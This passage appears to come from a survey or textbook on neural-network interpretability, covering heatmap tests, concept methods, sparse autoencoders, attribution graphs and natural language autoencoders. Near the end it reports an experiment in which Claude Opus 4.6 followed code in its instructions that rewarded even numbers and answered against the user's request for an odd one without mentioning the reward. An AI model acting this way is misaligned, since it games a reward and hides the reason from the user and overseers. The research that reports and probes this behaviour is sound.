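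Researchers can also use known answers to check the deletion tests themselves. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, using the same backgrounds for every shape so that only the shape identified the class. The networks were about 99% accurate. The researchers then checked which quality measures rated heatmaps higher when they highlighted the shape. Average Drop agreed least with the correct answer, both here and on FunnyBirds. A measure called ROAD did better. It blends deleted pixels into their surroundings and compares deleting the most important pixels first with deleting the least important first.

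### Planted shortcuts

Many people want heatmaps mainly to catch a network that relies on the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues tested this with shapes on textured backgrounds. When the background carried no information about the class, 94–96% of the credit in a convolutional network fell on the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared on certain backgrounds, that share fell to 50–53%, as expected if the network had learned to use the background.

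The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a similar exercise, in which a white square of 5 by 5 pixels is added to the top left corner of every training image of a car but to none of the cats. The network learns to use the square. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap was on it 96% of the time for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On images without the square, the brightest point was still in that corner 56% of the time for the gradient and 92% for Grad-CAM, presumably because the network still uses the corner, where the absence of a square suggests a cat.

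These results are encouraging, but a heatmap may also highlight a mark that the network doesn't use. *Feature salience* (2026) compared networks trained on three sets of images: one where a watermark predicted the class, one where it appeared equally often in every class, and one with no watermarks. All five attribution methods clearly highlighted the watermark in test images, whichever set the network had trained on. Some of the heatmaps resembled the output of a simple edge filter, as in the tests by Adebayo and colleagues. A watermark has sharp edges, so it stands out whether or not the network uses it. An engineer who sees a highlighted watermark should remove it from the image and check whether the prediction changes.

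## Can a model be explained in human concepts?

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that affected a score, but not what the network detected there. If the heatmap for "zebra" covers the animal's flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, the colours or the outline. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so the husky heatmap can't explain why the network classified the photograph as "Siberian husky".

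Concept-based explanations are meant to describe a model using properties people have words for, such as stripes or bone spurs. Researchers either look for these concepts in a network that is already trained or build a network that has to use them.

### Stripes and zebras

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user defines a concept by collecting pictures of it, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes.

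To find out whether the "zebra" score depends on stripes, the user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer, so that each photograph becomes a point in that layer's activation space. A linear classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the striped points from the random ones. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$.

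For each photograph $x$ of a zebra, the method computes how fast the zebra score changes when the layer's activations move slightly in that direction:

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x)$ is the list of activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns them into the zebra score. Suppose the layer has only two units, $v$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1). Then $S$ is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so making the activations slightly more "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive, so if $S$ is positive for 90 out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.9.

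Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, dots got a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the textures that passed, stripes always ranked as most important.

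The method also showed that the concept "red" mattered for classifying fire engines and "female" for classifying aprons. Thirty pictures of arms were enough to confirm that GoogLeNet associated arms with dumbbells, as Mordvintsev and colleagues had suspected from the images they generated.

For a stricter test, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions written on them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed roughly how much each network relied on the picture itself, and the TCAV scores closely tracked that accuracy. They then showed 50 people heatmaps from two of the networks and asked how important the picture and the caption had been. People answered correctly only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about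 as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

TCAV also helped explain a medical model's mistakes. The model graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 and often rated mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). TCAV showed that a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 was also raising the score for grade 1. A doctor who saw the result wanted the model to give that sign less weight.

The user still has to think of the right concept, and the vector captures whatever the example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, probably because CEOs often wear suits. The TCAV score also ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the zebra score only slightly can get the maximum of 1 if it always raises it.

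### Matching units with labels

Network Dissection takes a unit and searches a list of concepts for the best match. For this method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for over 1,000 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears.

For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the image and keeps the region $M$ above that level. It then compares $M$ with the labelled region $L$ for every concept:

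$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

The numerator and denominator are pixel counts, summed over the images. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 300 and they share 40, the overlap is 40/360, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its highest overlap with any label is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

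ResNet had detectors for the most concepts in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a place such as a kitchen requires recognising several objects. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour.

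Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match human concepts better than mixtures of units do. They randomly rotated the activation space of one AlexNet layer, which made each new "unit" a mixture of the old ones. The next layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network's outputs stay the same, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. A network can therefore become less readable without becoming less accurate. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, also left far fewer detectors, even though it raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5%.

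The quality of the automatic labels is limited by the concepts in Broden. In the last layer of AlexNet, people accepted the automatic label for 71% of the units that had a clear meaning, compared with 91% for labels written by people. The gap was wider in the first layer, at 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for simple patterns. The method labelled one unit "chequered" that a person had labelled "windows". A unit that consistently responds to a concept missing from Broden still scores badly, so the method is poorly suited to specialised networks, such as those that distinguish bird species. A matching label shows what activates a unit, but not whether the unit affects the output.

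### The case for readable models

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because then it would be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

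An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, found that the formula depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS was racially biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a formula that includes race could match the scores even if COMPAS did not use race.

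Rudin disputes the claim by supporters of complex models that readable ones are less accurate, calling it a myth at least for data with meaningful columns. On records from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, is about as accurate as a learned model with three rules. That model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its simplicity also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff enter 1% of the COMPAS factors wrongly, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

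The COMPAS comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if the company published it. Her experience with New York's electricity grid is better evidence. Different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data, but readable models revealed errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

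Rudin proposes banning unreadable models for certain decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. She accepts that readable models take more work and expertise to build, and that readability is much harder to define for images.

### Predicting the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, predicts a list of named concepts from an image $x$, and the second, $f$, predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one for knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and another for photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

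They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts and $f$ learns from their true values. In sequential training, $f$ learns from the values that $g$ predicts. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda L_{\text{concepts}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much errors in the concepts count. The X-ray error below is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

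| Training | X-ray error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, where the concepts are the ones radiologists use for grading. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. It helped when the researchers pasted each species onto one type of background for training and a different type for testing. The standard network then misclassified 63% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model misclassified 48%.

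The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept and see the answer change. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can set that concept to its correct value. Replacing two concepts with their true values lowered the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections in this simulation came from the dataset's labels, so the result doesn't show how well a radiologist would do in practice.

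Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes later designs that avoid this step. In these designs, a language model lists the concepts, and a second model, which matches images with text, detects them.

### Information that leaks past the concepts

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained X-ray models with one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as with all ten concepts. These models must have been passing on information about the grade that the concept itself doesn't contain.

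This is possible because the bottleneck holds numbers. A network might output 0.91 for "bone spur" when the disease is mild and 0.97 when it is severe. Both numbers mean "yes" to a radiologist, but $f$ can use the difference. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. In one of Koh and colleagues' joint models, with a very small $\lambda$, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the answers slightly worse.

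Independent training largely prevents leakage, because $f$ is not trained on the predicted numbers. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that it may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended. Another remedy is to round each predicted concept to yes or no. On the birds, however, independent training was about four percentage points less accurate than joint training, so at least part of the joint model's accuracy may have come from leakage. This weakens the claim that making a model readable reduces its accuracy only slightly.

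Researchers now measure leakage directly. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the score

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $I(\hat{c}_i, y)$ is how much the predicted concept reveals about the answer $y$, $I(c_i, y)$ is how much the true concept reveals, and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. A low score isn't always reassuring. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored only 0.002, but ECBM predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so nothing needs to leak.

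Margeloiu and colleagues also made heatmaps for individual concepts in the bird models. The heatmap for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" missed the legs. They concede that the heatmap methods may be at fault, but the training labels are another possible explanation. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a network could predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from its head.

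### This looks like that

Prototype networks need no concept labels, because they compare parts of an image with parts of training images. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) presented in *This Looks Like That*; Rudin was one of the researchers. A convolutional network turns a photograph of a bird into a 7 by 7 grid, with a list of activations at each position. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes for each species, each a list of the same length, and compares every prototype $p$ with every position $z$:

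$$s = \log\frac{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The closer the two lists are, the higher the similarity $s$. The network keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, and each species' score is a weighted sum of these values. During training, the method replaces each prototype with the nearest list from a training image of the same species, so the user can see the patch it came from.

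For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, ProtoPNet computed a similarity of 6.5 between the bird's head and a prototype head, and 4.4 between its wing and a prototype wing. ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same network without prototypes, and was more accurate with two of the six networks tested.

The explanation assumes that patches the network treats as similar also look similar to a person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that either kind of similarity can occur without the other. They took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to see. The network still predicted the same species, but it now matched a prototype of a head with the bird's stomach.

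In a more realistic experiment, they saved the training images of half the species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when data come from different sources. The compressed and original versions of a test photograph looked nearly identical, but the similarity scores dropped sharply when the network received the original. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, but a user looking at the matched patches would have seen only heads and wings.

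Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust, though less accurate. They worry most about medical images, where people may not notice that a match makes no sense. ProtoPNet's final weighted sum is easy to read, but the similarities it combines come from an ordinary convolutional network, which is as hard to understand as any other.

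### Contributions that add up

FaCT is designed to make the whole path from pixels to score traceable. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, combined two existing components. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, supplies the concepts, so nobody has to choose them in advance. The other layers are of a type called B-cos, which has no biases and acts on each particular input as a weighted sum. The score for a class is then exactly

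$$S_c = \sum_k w_k(u)\, u_k$$

where $u_k$ is the activation of concept $k$ and $w_k(u)$ is its weight for this image. Each concept's activation is, in turn, an exact sum of contributions from the pixels. For one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" supplied 4.3% of the score.

Different classes share concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. When FaCT classified a basketball picture as volleyball, concepts that seemed to represent balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to the scores for both classes. The largest loss of ImageNet accuracy from adding the sparse autoencoder to the B-cos networks was under 3%.

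Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed 38 volunteers the ten images that most activated a concept and asked them to rate, on a five-point scale, how easily they could find a meaning in it. The volunteers rated FaCT's concepts much higher than the ordinary channels of a B-cos network. Adding heatmaps of each concept raised the ratings further, by about half a point for concepts in early layers. Some patterns, such as upward curves, made sense to people only with the heatmaps. The volunteers rated only whether a concept seemed meaningful and did not have to predict what the model would do.

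Although the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score, removing a concept may not lower the score by the amount it contributed. The weights depend on all the concepts present, so removing one can change what the others contribute. The contributions were still a good guide to importance. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of contribution, the scores fell faster than with other ways of ranking them. Putting the concepts into words remains difficult. An automatic labelling tool sensibly named two of the concepts in the basketball picture "balls" and "jerseys", but its best name for the one that seemed to represent limbs was "flexible".

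## How are the internal states of language models made readable?

FaCT found its concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers use mostly on language models. Nobody could list a language model's concepts in advance, because its activations can represent anything people write about.

### Attention maps and the logit lens

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in every layer. The list at a given layer is the token's activation there. The oldest pictures of this process are attention maps, which show how much each token draws on every other token. For the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a map might show that the last word draws heavily on "Dallas". It would not show what the model took from that position, which might be the city's name, its state or just that it is a place. The map also leaves out everything the ordinary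 units do afterwards.

The logit lens looks at the contents of an activation. At the end of its calculation, a language model multiplies the last activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier activation $h$ and lists the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, writes it as

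$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

where norm rescales the activation. This needs no training, and it may reveal that "Austin" is already the leading candidate several layers before the end. But the result is only a list of single tokens. No token stands for "this user may not be a native speaker of English", and an early layer may also hold information in a form that the final step cannot read.

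### More features than units

Single units in a language model are hard to read because most are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than a layer has units by giving each feature its own direction in the activation space instead of its own unit.

Superposition can be illustrated with two units and three features. Suppose the features have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. Multiplying the activation by a feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results gives a reading of how strongly that feature is present. If only the first feature is present, the activation is (1, 0) and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into 0, so the later layers receive the correct values,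 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are present together, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), and both readings are 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once. This is a reasonable assumption for text, since most passages have nothing to do with Dallas, tetracycline or Go. The first unit is polysemantic because it takes part in all three features.

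Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, state the general hypothesis as

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

where $x$ is an activation of $n$ numbers, the $f_j$ are the directions of $m$ features, and nearly all of the strengths $a_j$ are 0. The number of features $m$ is much larger than $n$.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions and strengths from the activations alone. Its encoder calculates a strength for every entry in a dictionary, and its decoder adds up the entries in those proportions to rebuild the activation:

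$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary entry, which is a direction. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The first term penalises a poor copy of the activation, and the second penalises the use of many entries at high strength. Without the second term, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from a mixture of all the entries, and individual entries would not need to have a specific meaning. Some newer designs drop this penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths. For Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model whose activations have 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 were active for a typical token. The first sparse autoencoders for small transformers found features for DNA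 sequences and legal language, among others.

The features have no labels after training. To label one, a researcher collects the passages in which it is most active and looks for what they have in common, much as in feature visualisation with photographs. With tens of thousands of features, this is too much work for people, so a second language model writes the labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to score them. A language model receives a label and some passages with certain words marked, and must identify the passages in which the marked words really activate the feature. The label scores higher the more often the model is right.

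A label can score well on this test and still give the wrong idea of what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were both active on the word "green" when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. The passages that activated them most looked alike, and both features directly promoted words related to green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect on it. The second feature connected mainly to later features for colour codes in web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

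In a small follow-up, Claude Opus 4.7 was given groups of three to five similar-looking features and had to pick the one in each group that would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is random, it averaged 0.457 when it saw only the passages that activated each feature most. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to improved the average to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

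### Testing the dictionaries

Adebayo and colleagues tested heatmap methods by randomising a network's weights. Heap and colleagues applied the same test to sparse autoencoders, using the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion weights. In many cases, the labels for a randomised model's features scored about as well as the labels for the trained model's features, although the gap was clearer for the smallest models. As a control, the researchers kept the trained model but gave each word new random numbers every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. Apparently, some of the structure that a sparse autoencoder finds is already in the text, and a random network passes it on.

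The features from the trained models were more interesting, however. They became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while those from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens in every layer. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found only a slightly higher labelling score for a trained model than for a random one, but the trained model did much better on most of the other measures, such as whether a handful of features is enough to detect a concept. So the labelling score is a poor test, but the similar scores do not show that sparse autoencoders find nothing the model has learned.

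Autoencoders can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of their dictionary entries are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues showed this with artificial activations whose true features were known. They made each activation, a list of 100 numbers, by combining about 20 of 3,200 random directions (the features), and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of 3,200 entries. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features were much more common than others, the autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, recovered 43%.

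The true features of real activations are unknown, so the researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with restricted versions. One used a dictionary of fixed random directions, another required each dictionary entry to stay close to a random starting direction, and a third used a fixed random encoder.

| Measure | Ordinary | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
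| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restricted versions still learned a good deal. An entry that had to stay "close" could turn by up to 37 degrees, and an autoencoder with a random dictionary can still learn when to use each entry. But if a method with random parts scores this well, a high score on these measures is weak evidence that a dictionary matches the model's own features.

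Results on practical tasks have also been disappointing. Researchers usually compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations with labelled examples, like the one behind concept activation vectors. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested both on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that differed from the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, and the team gave basic research on them a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, chose conditions in which they expected the autoencoders' features to help. The autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the results.

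A probe can detect only what a researcher has thought to look for, but researchers can also use a dictionary to find things they did not expect. They can then combine dictionary features into a larger explanation of how one feature leads to another.

### Tracing one answer

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) investigates this with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features contributed to which others on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one.

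The researchers first train a replacement model. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point, but a graph has to show how one activation produces the next. They therefore use a transcoder, which learns to imitate what the ordinary units in each layer do. Its features read the activation $x^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ and contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

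Here $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the imitation of the units' output, and JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that also sets small positive values to 0. Training again rewards accuracy and the use of few features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Replacing all the ordinary units with a transcoder changes the model's behaviour considerably. In a test on an 18-layer model, the replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was very confident or wrong.

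To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct the replacement model so that its output matches the original model's exactly. They add error nodes, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The match holds only for that prompt, and the corrected model may compute the output through different steps.

With the attention proportions fixed, features influence one another through plain weighted sums. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

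$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between the two. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it contributes 1.5. A feature's incoming edges add up to the sum that determines its activation, so each edge is a kind of gradient times input, calculated between features instead of from the pixels or words.

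The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the parts that most influence the output, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes remain, and the researchers read the passages that activate each one, label it, and group similar nodes by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas". Features for "capital" activate a group of features that promotes the names of capitals. This group and the "Texas" features together activate "say Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use this shortcut as well as the two-step route.

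The graph describes only the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model, having fixed their labels and groups beforehand. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the group that promotes the names of capitals weakened too, while "Texas" was largely unaffected. When they suppressed that group directly, the model's answer was no longer a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This swap should not have worked if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

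This is some of the best evidence any method in the field has produced, but Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs show what information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, which an attention map does not. But they take the attention proportions as given, so, like an attention map, they don't explain why the model attended to that word.

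### Training a readable language model

Rudin's advice was to build a readable model instead of explaining an unreadable one, and an OpenAI team has tried this with small language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training forces the vast majority of the weights to be zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers then remove everything the model doesn't need for a given task, and the parts that remain are the task's circuit. At the same level of performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model.

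*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a circuit that closes quoted strings in Python code, where the closing quotation mark must match the opening one. Two units near the start of the network produce one number that marks any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. In a later layer, attention finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit still works when the researchers delete the rest of the model, and deleting the circuit's few connections makes the model fail at the task. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

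Sparse models take far more compute to train and run than ordinary models of similar ability, and the OpenAI team doubts that anyone will build a leading model this way. The team also found it difficult to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It has early results on using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary one, but it would again be unclear whether the substitute works in the same way as the original.

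### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, inserted where a word's numbers would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to produce the original activation. The loss is the average squared error

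$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the activation, $z$ is the verbaliser's text and AR is the reconstructor. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a reconstructor that always produces the average activation $\bar{h}$.

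The reconstructor learns by gradient in the usual way, but the verbaliser learns by trial and error because it has to choose definite words, and a gradient cannot pass through such a choice. The verbaliser writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable, or even to be about the activation. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. For a warm start, the researchers therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at a random point and asked it what a language model would have to be "thinking about" there. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training,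 a penalty kept the verbaliser's language from drifting too far. The final FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbaliser's text was related to the model's behaviour by reusing an example from Lindsey and colleagues. The prompt is the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found that features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. In Claude Opus 4.6, the verbaliser's text at the line break also repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

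The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout this text. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations, and the researchers scaled the difference between them and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the scaling was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

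An activation built from text full of mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, a problem that another experiment avoided. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the verbaliser's text so that even numbers brought a penalty, then used the edit to change a single token's activation. This made odd answers much more common and worked better than a random change. The setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reliably reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

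The method also helped researchers find the cause of a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text mentioned the language long before the model used it, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a foreign speaker. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

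### Invented details

The same texts contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers recommend reading the texts for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

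*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examines how much the reconstruction depends on particular statements. Using a published natural language autoencoder for the model Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time, and measured the reconstruction again after each change. Only about 2% of the changes made a noticeable difference. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic that the activation was known to contain. The reconstructions seem to depend mainly on the gist of the text, since they held up under paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words.

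In another test, Denamganaï gave a language model the verbaliser's text and asked it to pick the true description of a conversation from fluent false ones with one or two details changed. For Qwen, the text closed only 12% of the gap between guessing and a perfect ranking, and for Google's Gemma-3-12B about 25%. The logit lens closed at most 7%, and reading the conversation itself closed 92–100%. It was much easier to tell which of several different conversations the text came from.

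### Identifying an activation and explaining it

These errors concern the input, so anyone can catch them by rereading the conversation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise a problem that would remain even if every such detail were right. A text scores well if it leads to the right activation, whether or not its explanation is true. For example, the verbaliser might write that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, so the score need not depend on the claim about softening bad news. If the verbaliser had written instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction might have been just as good.

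Šekrst and Geld take the Dallas experiment as their standard. The "Texas" label implied that swapping in "California" would change the answer to "Sacramento", and the model's output could have contradicted that prediction. They accept that this check also has a limit, because the features belong to the transcoder while the answer comes from the original model.

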